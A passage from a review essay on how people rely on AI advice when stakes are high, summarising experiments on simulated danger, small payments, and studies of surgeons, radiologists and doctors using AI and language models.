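On this view, experts should be the hardest to persuade because they have the best reasons to be confident. There is some evidence that they discount good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on an algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They also found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgment rather than someone else's.

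This reluctance may have little to do with machines. In the experiments in *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), people stuck too closely to their own first estimates when an AI advised them, and slightly more so when a human did. Radiologists who set aside an AI's reading and controllers who reject a tool's advice may have the same habit, and might ignore a colleague too. They may also be right, since they are skilled.

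Knowing about AI is different from being good at the task. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching to the AI's answer, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers think that a little knowledge leads people to overestimate AI and that they learn its limits as they gain more. However, the sample included few real experts, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

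Familiarity with AI also affects whether people support some dangerous uses of it. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. In 2020, support for vehicles was 9% higher among people with a lot of experience and knowledge of AI than among those with little, and support for surgery was 10% higher. Support for weapons was the lowest of the four and showed no such difference.

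The researchers also expected that people who already let others drive them would be more willing to let a machine drive them. Over 60% of people who had used a ride-sharing app supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who never had. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. People without a driving licence were also slightly more supportive than people with one, but only 123 people had no licence, and the difference could be due to chance.

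These results fit the view, since people who drive themselves have a skill to be confident in. But the survey did not measure self-confidence, and people who use ride-sharing apps may just like new technology. The researchers also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for self-driving vehicles, because almost nobody operates on themselves, but they did not find it. The survey measured opinions, not reliance, and people were generally less willing to use the technology themselves than to support its use in society.

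### Whether danger changes self-confidence

If self-confidence decides who defers, the effect of danger depends on how it changes self-confidence. Fear may make people doubt their own judgment and defer more, or it may make them feel that only they can be relied on when a life is at stake, and so defer less. Dangerous jobs can also end up with more confident workers, because people who doubt themselves may leave, and those who stay may gain confidence from years without an accident.

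None of the experiments on self-confidence settles this, because none varied the danger and measured its effect on people's confidence. Ma and colleagues chose a low-risk task so that attitudes to risk would not interfere. Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment could lose at most a £2 bonus, although the paper describes finance as a high-stakes field. The aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were imaginary, and there was no harmless version of the task for comparison. Holbrook's drone operators were unsure of themselves and mostly deferred to the robot, as the view predicts, but this does not show whether the pictures they saw beforehand had made them less sure.

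Danger could also change trust and self-confidence by the same amount, leaving reliance unchanged. If an operator's trust falls from 7 to 5 and their self-confidence from 6 to 4, the gap is still 1. This could explain why some researchers find no effect of the stakes, but it also makes the view hard to refute, since a rise, a fall or no change in deference would each fit some combination of trust and self-confidence. To test the view, researchers would have to vary the stakes, record both ratings before each decision, and compare people with the same gap. If those with more at stake still deferred less, something other than trust and self-confidence would have to explain it.

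## Whether the stakes themselves change reliance

If the danger increases while the task and the system stay the same, the first view predicts that people will turn to a human, the second that they will defer to the system as much as before, the third that they will check it more, and the fourth that they will rely on it differently only if the danger alters their trust or self-confidence. Few researchers have tested this directly, and their results are mixed.

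### Creating risk without danger

Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to serious injury, so they use substitutes. The simplest is a story in which mistakes have terrible consequences, as in Holbrook's drone task. UC Merced's *Study* reports that, in follow-up interviews and surveys, participants seemed to take those decisions seriously. But people can want to get an answer right without feeling afraid. Other researchers threaten to keep volunteers longer without pay if they do badly, or take money away for wrong answers, but these losses, though real, are trivial compared with a crash.

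A newer method simulates danger with heights in virtual reality. People at a virtual edge react, physically and psychologically, much as they do at a real one, even though they know they are on a laboratory floor. They can take off the headset if the experience becomes too unpleasant. Because the simulated danger is to the volunteer's own body, the method represents the risks faced by drivers and pilots better than those faced by surgeons and controllers, whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

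### A repair 70 metres up

Steffen Hösterey built a virtual reality testbed of this kind for a doctoral dissertation. In its first full experiment, 65 people played technicians at a communications mast on another planet. In each round, a capsule took them to a fault either half a metre or 70 metres up, and they had to walk across a ramp to repair it. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the technician first coated it with the right alloy. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not get back to the capsule in time fell for a second and a half before the picture faded to white.

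Technicians could work out the atmospheric condition by taking up to four readings, such as temperature and radiation. For 31 people, an automated aid only narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so they still had to take at least two readings. For the other 34, it gave a full diagnosis and the recipe for the coating, so they could skip the readings. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis. In fact, it was never wrong. Each person completed 32 rounds, alternating between blocks of four low-stakes and four high-stakes rounds.

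People with the full diagnosis checked more of the relevant readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. They checked less as the experiment went on and nothing went wrong, but this decline was much smaller at 70 metres. People with the narrower aid checked equally often at both heights, since they could not do the task without checking. Even at 70 metres, people with the full diagnosis checked less than the other group, so height reduced but did not eliminate the effect of having an answer on the screen.

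People took only a little extra care at height. Those with the full diagnosis averaged 42.6 seconds per round there, compared with 38.7 near the ground, and some of that difference may have come from walking carefully.

Stated trust did not change with height. It rose over the experiment in both groups, as people got used to an aid that kept being right. People could trust the aid equally at both heights and still have reason to check it more at 70 metres, because an error there was no more likely but would do more harm. On the third view, that greater harm is reason enough to check more. The decline in checking near the ground looks more like the complacency described by the second view.

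The researchers excluded 17 of the 82 people who came. Technical faults ruled out five, seven could not do the task properly, one met the criterion for a fear of heights, and one stopped after first going up. The other three never checked the aid in any round, so they relied on it completely at both heights. They were presumably in the group given the full diagnosis. Including them with the 34 others in that group would shrink the group's average effect of height by about 8%, because their reliance did not change. The effect would remain, but the test of whether height affected the two groups differently was only just significant (p ≈ 0.045) and might no longer have passed the usual threshold. Excluding these three also means the experiment shows little about the people who over-rely most.

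Because the aid made no errors, it is unclear whether the extra checks would have caught one. Participants also rated the high ramp as less risky by the last block than after the first, and professionals who have faced a danger for years have had far longer to get used to it.

### Choosing between a human and a machine

In an experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010), people relied less on an automated route-planning aid when the scenario included serious driving hazards. This fits the first view, although people who rely less on an aid may be checking its routes or planning their own, and neither is the same as preferring a human.

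Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, found something closer to the opposite. Their 40 participants picked routes for a military convoy, using an automated map that gave information about each route and a human aid who recommended one. As the risk of attack rose across three scenarios, participants relied less on the human, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human and the map.

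This result does not show that people lean towards automation in danger, though other researchers have cited it as evidence that they do. The human adviser gave no reasons and, in the high-risk scenario, always contradicted the map's record of past attacks. A sensible person would doubt unexplained advice to take the road with more past attacks, whoever gave it. To show a preference for machines, the experimenters would have needed a condition in which a machine gave the unexplained advice and a human presented the record.

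Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, repeated the convoy task with 126 students, each of whom made one choice. Students who thought the situation riskier reported more trust in the human, an intelligence officer who spoke in a video, while trust in the map had no clear link to perceived risk. The researchers say this directly contrasts with the earlier result, but the two experiments measured different things. Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the task had felt instead of varying the danger, and they analysed trust ratings rather than routes. The students rated both risk and trust after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

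*Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024) also compared human and AI advisers. According to *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), the experiment found that trust in AI fell relative to trust in humans when the risk was high, and that risk affected stated trust more than actual reliance. Others sometimes cite the experiment as showing that people are readier to use AI when errors are costly. Fike, Wang and Bashir's summary is brief and second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to count the experiment as support for a preference for AI.

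Slightly better evidence suggests that people see AI as the safer choice for important decisions. Araujo and colleagues (2020) described automated decisions in the media, health and justice to a Dutch sample. People rated decisions with major consequences as less risky when an AI made them than when human experts did. They rated AI and expert decisions about equally risky when the consequences were minor.

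In a later German experiment on a narrower question, 221 participants imagined applying for a job through a system that either invited suitable candidates to an interview or immediately sent them a contract to sign. The researchers treated the contract as the high-impact decision and found no significant difference in perceived risk between the two. The comparison is a poor test of danger, because an unexpected job offer would do the applicant little harm. Neither experiment measured whether people would use the AI.

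### Whether trust guides behaviour only under risk

Stakes might also change how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. If nothing bad can happen, someone who distrusts a system can follow it anyway to get the task over with. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls risk "a prerequisite to the existence of Human-AI trust". A loan officer using an AI credit score faces a risk because the applicant may default, but a student clicking through a simulation may face none.

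Chancey and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with an automated aid whose reliability varied. They told some participants that a poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay, and told the others nothing of the kind. They then used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reliability on behaviour into two steps:

$$\text{effect through trust} = a \times b$$

Here *a* is how much a more reliable aid raises stated trust, and *b* is how much each additional point of trust raises compliance. Suppose a more reliable aid raises trust by 2 points, and each point makes people 5 percentage points more likely to comply. The effect through trust is 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. If *b* is zero, people may still comply more with the more reliable aid, but their stated trust does not explain the increase.

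Chancey and colleagues found an effect through trust only among people who faced the threat of a longer session. Two earlier experiments that did not vary risk, by Bustamante (2009) and by Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), found no such effect. In a later study in the virtual reality testbed, Hösterey found that trust linked the aid's reliability to people's behaviour only under risk, and only when a single question measured trust. Hösterey concludes that trust ratings are a limited substitute for observing behaviour, even when risk is present.

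These results agree reasonably well, but a link that is statistically significant in one group and not in another may be only slightly stronger in the first. If the finding is right, a survey taken where nothing is at stake would be a poor guide to what a surgeon will do, and an experiment without stakes could make people seem to defer to AI more than they do at work.

Sato and colleagues (2020) similarly threatened one group with having to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. Participants had an aid that only provided information. The threat made no overall difference to performance, attention or stated trust, although people with a high workload reported slightly more trust under threat. The technicians with the narrower aid did not change their checking at height either. When an aid leaves people to work out the answer themselves, they may have little room to change how much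 they rely on it.

### Losing money for wrong answers

The largest experiments on stakes use small payments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to make up, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

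In three of the five experiments, the researchers told half the participants that they would gain 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gain nor lose if they said they did not know. The table shows the results of the experiment that included a reminder of these rules with every question. That experiment had 843 participants, and those with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it.

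| | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said they did not know | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answered wrongly | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Payment made people rely on the AI somewhat less. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. Payment did not improve accuracy among people without the AI, so those with the AI probably did better because they followed its bad advice less often. Some may have looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this.

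But access to the AI had a far larger effect than the money. At the stated rates, paid participants with the AI would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents. Answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. These sums were not negligible, since the basic payment for taking part was only 30 pence.

The other two experiments with payments gave similar results. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised the share of correct answers only from 7% to 14%. In the experiment that also asked about confidence, people with access to the AI were much surer of their answers (76 out of 100, against 30 without it), and payment did not significantly reduce their confidence. On the fourth view, an AI's answer would make people surer of what they now believe, and so less likely to doubt the answer. The danger of a mistake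 would then affect them less, because people who feel sure do not expect to make one.

Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with what Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender". Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. This supports the second view's claim that stakes don't protect people from bad advice, but payment could still have weakened the pattern, as the payments for film answers did.

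Money had a less consistent effect in Haduong and Smith's experiments on fake hotel reviews (*Raising the Stakes*, 2024). In the first experiment, 85 online workers judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine, saw an AI's answer and judged again. Forty received fixed pay. The other 45 could lose part of a bonus for each mistake, 80 cents out of $2 on one set of eight reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the other.

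Participants who could lose a bonus changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay. The two groups' overall accuracy was almost the same, at 49% and 48%. On the 80-cent reviews, participants with a bonus at stake were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch when the AI was right, and no less likely to keep their own answer when it was wrong. On the 10-cent reviews, they switched to the AI's wrong answers more often than those on fixed pay.

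Haduong and Smith first concluded that pressure improves decisions made with AI, but their evidence was weak. They report a p-value of 0.008 for the improvement in switching but an effect size of 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference, which is hard to reconcile in so small a sample. The pressure may also have ended before the eight reviews did, because three mistakes used up the $2 bonus and a person who is right about half the time makes about four.

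A revised version, which added explanations of the AI's answers, "did not find consistent benefits". People with money at stake spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little effect on how well they did. A 30-second time limit did much more harm. People rushed, finishing in about 20 seconds on average, and relied heavily on the AI. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

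In safety-critical work, danger and time pressure often occur together. If a patient is bleeding, the surgeon has more reason to check an AI's output but less time to do it. People could therefore defer to the AI more in dangerous situations, even if the danger itself makes them more careful.

### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Task and participants | Source of the stakes | Measure | Result with higher stakes |
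|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hösterey | Repairs in virtual reality, 65 people | Height of 70 m instead of 0.5 m | Readings checked, stated trust | More checking of full diagnoses, same trust |
| Perkins and colleagues | Route planning with an automated aid | Story about road hazards | Reliance on the aid | Less reliance |
| Lyons and Stokes | Convoy routes, 40 people | Story about attacks | Reliance on a human aid or a map | Less reliance on the human |
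| Pearson and colleagues | One convoy route, 126 students | None varied; students rated the risk | Stated trust | More trust in the human if risk seemed higher |
| Sato and colleagues | Several tasks with an information aid | Threat of repeating the experiment | Performance, attention, stated trust | No overall effect |
| Chancey and colleagues | Task with an aid of varying reliability | Threat of unpaid extra time | Whether trust explains compliance | Trust explains compliance only under threat |
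| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film questions, 2,508 people online | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Requests for advice, accuracy | Fewer requests, more accurate with bad advice |
| Haduong and Smith | Hotel reviews, 85 people online | Bonus reduced for each mistake | Answers changed, accuracy | More answers changed, same accuracy |

One possible explanation is that risk affects stated trust, checking and the choice of adviser differently. A trust rating is mostly a judgment about the system, which is the same whether the ramp is high or low. The decision to check an output also depends on how much harm an error could do. However, greater harm should not change which of two advisers a person chooses if it makes all their errors equally worse.

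The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The explanation fits the technicians' results well, and these are the best test of it because the researchers measured trust and checking in the same people. It also fits Sato's result. But in Fahnenstich's experiment, if Fike and colleagues describe it correctly, risk changed stated trust more than reliance, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

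The explanation also can't account for conflicting results from experiments that used similar measures. Higher stakes led some of the German business students to favour a human consultant, but led the convoy leaders to rely less on a human aid. When money was at stake, people consulted an AI less about films, but changed their answers more often after seeing an AI's assessment of hotel reviews.

People may instead move towards whatever looks safest in the task. For the convoy leaders, that was the road with the fewest recorded attacks. For the students, it may have been a respected consultant. People answering film questions could avoid any loss by saying they didn't know, whereas those judging hotel reviews had to answer. Most of them had little idea which reviews were fake, so the AI may have been the only help available. If this is right, whether danger makes people defer less depends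 on what else they can do. However, this explanation was fitted to the results afterwards, and it would be easy to name a "safest" option for almost any result.

The stakes had fairly small effects in all the experiments. People given a full diagnosis still checked less than others at a simulated 70 metres, and most people with money at stake still followed bad advice about films. These results count against the strong form of the first view, in which people reject machines once much depends on the answer. They also count against the hope that danger alone will make people careful enough, and against the claim that stakes make no difference. But the effect of raising the stakes from nothing to 10 cents, or from half a metre to a simulated 70, may be a poor guide to the effect of moving from an exercise to a real patient.

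### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would give the same people the same task at both heights, with an aid that is wrong at a known rate, such as one case in ten. Before each decision, participants would rate their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves. In some rounds they would choose between the aid and a human adviser, and in others they would receive an answer and could check it before acting. The aid and the human would have the same error rate in some rounds, and the aid would have a stated advantage in others. Both would give the same advice and explanations, which would remove the problem with the convoy experiment.

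The four views would then predict different results. If the first is right, more people will choose the human at 70 metres even when they know the aid is better. If the second is right, people will follow the aid's wrong answers about as often at either height. If the third is right, people will check more at height, especially where checks catch errors, but won't shift towards the worse adviser. If the fourth is right, height will make no difference among people with the same gap between trust and self-confidence.

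The experiment would need more people than most of those described here. In the German business experiment, the share choosing a human rose from 17% to 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 31%, researchers would need about 157 people in each group if each person made one choice, roughly twice as many as that experiment had. They would also need to set the same time limit at both heights, and to run several sessions to see whether extra checking lasts once people are used to the drop.

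Some participants should be professionals working on cases from their own field. A virtual ramp can't reproduce a surgeon's fear of harming a patient, so a realistic simulation of the professionals' work would have to replace the height. The researchers could still include all participants who never check, and report the results with and without them.

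## Surgeons and other clinicians

Volunteers in the experiments on stakes risked only a little money or time, but a patient can die if a doctor follows a wrong AI reading or rejects a right one. Doctors also have years of training to help them spot a machine's mistakes. If real danger and expertise protect people from relying on AI badly, we should see the effect in hospitals. But there is little evidence on surgeons, and much of what researchers know comes from radiologists and other doctors, who usually have minutes rather than seconds to decide.

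### AI in the operating room

Much of the AI that surgeons have tried recognises anatomy on video, as the pituitary and gallbladder systems do. Surgeons have also used it live in keyhole hernia repairs, where it highlights the loose connective tissue between layers. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence is useful* links this to shorter operations, partly because the surgeon and the assistant holding the camera could see the same target. Navigation systems instead show where an instrument is inside the patient, and some also calculate a route to the target.

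In a survey on robotic surgery, *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, 79.2% of surgeons said they never used AI during operations, although 75.5% were confident about relying on clinically validated tools. They rated anatomy recognition as the most useful function and help with decisions as one of the least useful.

A surgeon can overrule an overlay or a navigation display by not acting on it. Before an incision, the surgeon can pause to check it for as long as the patient is stable, but once an instrument is moving next to an artery, there may be no time to discover that the display is wrong. A robot that carried out a step by itself would put the surgeon in the same position as the motorway driver.

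### Surgeons given right and wrong advice

The 19 surgeons who judged gallbladder overlays accepted 61% of the wrong ones, but senior neurosurgeons did much better in a similar test. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked hospital staff in several countries whether each of 15 still frames from aneurysm operations contained an aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery that can burst during surgery. Nine months later, the researchers repeated the survey with an AI's answers included and told participants that the AI was 81% accurate. Senior neurosurgeons were right 77% of the time without the AI and 92% with it. The AI alone got 13 of the 15 frames right, or 87%.

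The AI made two mistakes, both missed aneurysms. The 12 senior neurosurgeons each reviewed both frames, for a total of 24 reviews. They missed an aneurysm in only 5 of their 84 reviews of frames that contained one, so they must have overruled the AI in at least 19 of the 24 reviews where it was wrong. The published counts also imply that they rejected its correct answers in 9 to 14 of 156 reviews.

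That is good reliance, but the frames may have made it easier. One of the aneurysms the AI missed was in clear view, and 85% of neurosurgeons had recognised it without help. Surgeons can also see whether an aneurysm is there, but choosing the best place to cut takes more judgment. This may be why the gallbladder surgeons found wrong advice harder to reject. Expertise also seems to matter, since operating-room nurses did no better with the AI on frames that contained an aneurysm (74% without the AI, 72% with it).

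Other researchers have shown that overlays can help, but they haven't shown what happens when overlays mislead. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, asked 20 surgeons to draw an incision line on images from stomach-cancer operations. Most were early in their careers, and the median surgeon had led three such operations. When AI coloured the pancreas and nearby vessels, the odds that experts rated a line as unsafe fell by 75%. However, every surgeon drew the line without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the case twice.

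In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, the surgeons found an important artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the AI, though they always found it with or without the AI. The overlay was rough. The area that both it and the experts marked as artery was only 28% of the area that either marked. An imprecise overlay may still be useful if surgeons need only a hint about where to look, as long as they don't cut along its edge.

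Surgeons also seem slightly too ready to accept fluent text from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an evaluation by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers about 15 complex heart cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% from unfavourable to favourable. The tendency is mild, since about 90% of the ratings stayed the same, and rating an answer is very different from operating based on it.

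### Injuries during sinus surgery

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* looks at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside patients' heads.

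Two of the patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both are suing. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." If the lawyer is right and the display was wrong, the surgeon was hardly ignoring his own judgment to follow the display. Surgeons use navigation because they cannot see everything around the instrument, so they may have little to check the display against.

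Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device or its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The FDA also cautions that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and cannot establish blame by themselves.

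The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 is hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used the device in each period. Incident reports are also more likely to record harm from following a faulty display than harm from ignoring a correct one. When a surgeon ignores a correct display and hurts someone, the report may never mention the device, so under-reliance is harder to detect.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

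Radiologists have had more exposure to AI, and researchers have measured their use of it in more detail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with background information about the patient that the AI did not have. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

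Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had already seen. A simplified version of the probability rule shows how the mistakes interact:

$$\text{odds after seeing the AI} = \text{odds before} \times R^{\,w}$$

R is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy, and w is the weight the radiologist gives that output. An ideal reasoner whose own information is independent of the AI's uses a weight of 1.

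Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's warning has an R of 6. The warning should raise the odds to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI half the proper weight multiplies the odds by only 2.45 (the square root of 6) and reaches 38%.

But suppose the AI reacted mostly to the same faint shadow that had already worried the radiologist. The warning then adds little, and its true R, given what the radiologist already knows, might be 1.5. The right answer is now 27%, but the radiologist does the same calculation as before and still arrives at 38%. The habit that caused too little reliance on the AI in the earlier case causes too much here.

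*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the same radiologists' data and also finds that they neglected the AI's advice. This agreement makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it isn't evidence from a second experiment.

### Mammogram readers misled by wrong scores

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found errors in the opposite direction. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes their study. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested score, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

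| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The middle column, which covers correct suggestions, also shows some under-reliance, because the radiologists overruled about a fifth of them.

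The study used no real AI and put no patients at risk, and the 30% error rate on the later mammograms was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The results therefore show that radiologists can be badly misled, but they don't measure how often this happens at work. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice was attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by about the same amount. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how doctors treat advice from any source.

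A missing warning can do as much damage as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The senior neurosurgeons did not show this effect, although the AI's mistakes in their test were also omissions.

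Doctors can be misled in this way and still do better with AI than without it. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes. Per 100 scans, errors fell from about 13 to fewer than 4, with fewer than 2 of them due to this bias.

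### How one profession makes both errors

Some of the contrast comes from how the experiments were designed. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists wrong scores, which created many chances to follow bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave to an AI's actual predictions, so their experiment was more likely to reveal neglect of good advice.

Doctors also differ in how much they rely on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which includes an experiment with doctors making diagnoses, found that people with very low trust in an AI tended to under-rely on it and people with very high trust tended to over-rely on it.

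The simplest explanation is that doctors often cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose a doctor sides with the AI in 70% of disagreements, whoever is right. In those disagreements, the doctor follows 70% of the AI's errors and rejects 30% of its correct answers. Trusting the AI more or less would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Feedback doesn't always help. In two experiments, an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. Doctors treated these patients and could see the results, but according to DHInsights, they were no better than lay people at noticing that the AI's categories were meaningless.

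### Five years of lung scans

Studies of real patients provide the best evidence on whether any of this happens at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist where to look.

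Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's warnings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned that the warnings were usually right, or may have stopped questioning them. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, which is evidence against a disaster, but a small number of missed clots would not show up in death rates.

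Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears and 84% of its warnings. Even a perfect radiologist would reject warnings far more often than all-clears, because clots are uncommon and many warnings are false alarms. On average, AI systems for this task detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of patients without one. If 150 of 1,000 patients had a clot, such a system would flag 132 of them along with 119 patients without one, so only 53% of its warnings would be right, compared with 98% of its all-clears. Radiologists accepted 84% of warnings, but this doesn't show that they accepted too many, because the hospital's system may have been better than average.

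Individual radiologists differed widely from the hospital's averages. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the warnings while others accepted nearly all. The group that moved the cursor over few of the AI's alerts (8%) and the group that did so often (45%) both agreed with 81% of its warnings. The group in between (26%) agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI while the most engaged examined its warnings critically, which would mean that doctors can have the same agreement rate for different reasons.

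When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot although the AI found none, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. These scans do not establish who was right at first, because the original diagnosis may have been wrong or the clot may have dissolved by then.

### Doctors and language models

Language models now diagnose well enough that clinicians who are reluctant to use them may miss correct diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored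 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

If a generalist and the system each diagnosed 100 of the hard cases and their errors were independent, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53 (83 × 0.64), and the doctor would be right and the system wrong in about 6 (36 × 0.17). A doctor who always overruled the system would therefore lose about 53 correct diagnoses and gain about 6. If the two tend to find the same cases hard, the doctor would correct even fewer of the system's errors. A specialist might correct more, and so might a doctor who could examine a real patient.

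The physicians in this comparison did not have the AI, so their scores do not show whether they would have deferred to it. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that many would not. They gave 50 doctors written cases and let half use GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A typical doctor with access to GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher by copying its answers. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that, in a later randomised trial, GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions.

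Doctors can also make mistakes by following a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

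Doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to look at the optional advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training course did not prevent over-reliance, but the trial can't show whether the course reduced it because there were no untrained doctors for comparison.

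*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light whose colour showed the average rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light probably did more to help doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones, because the general accuracy figure is the same for both.

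### Detection after the AI is switched off

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. A randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues tested software that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in smaller adenomas.

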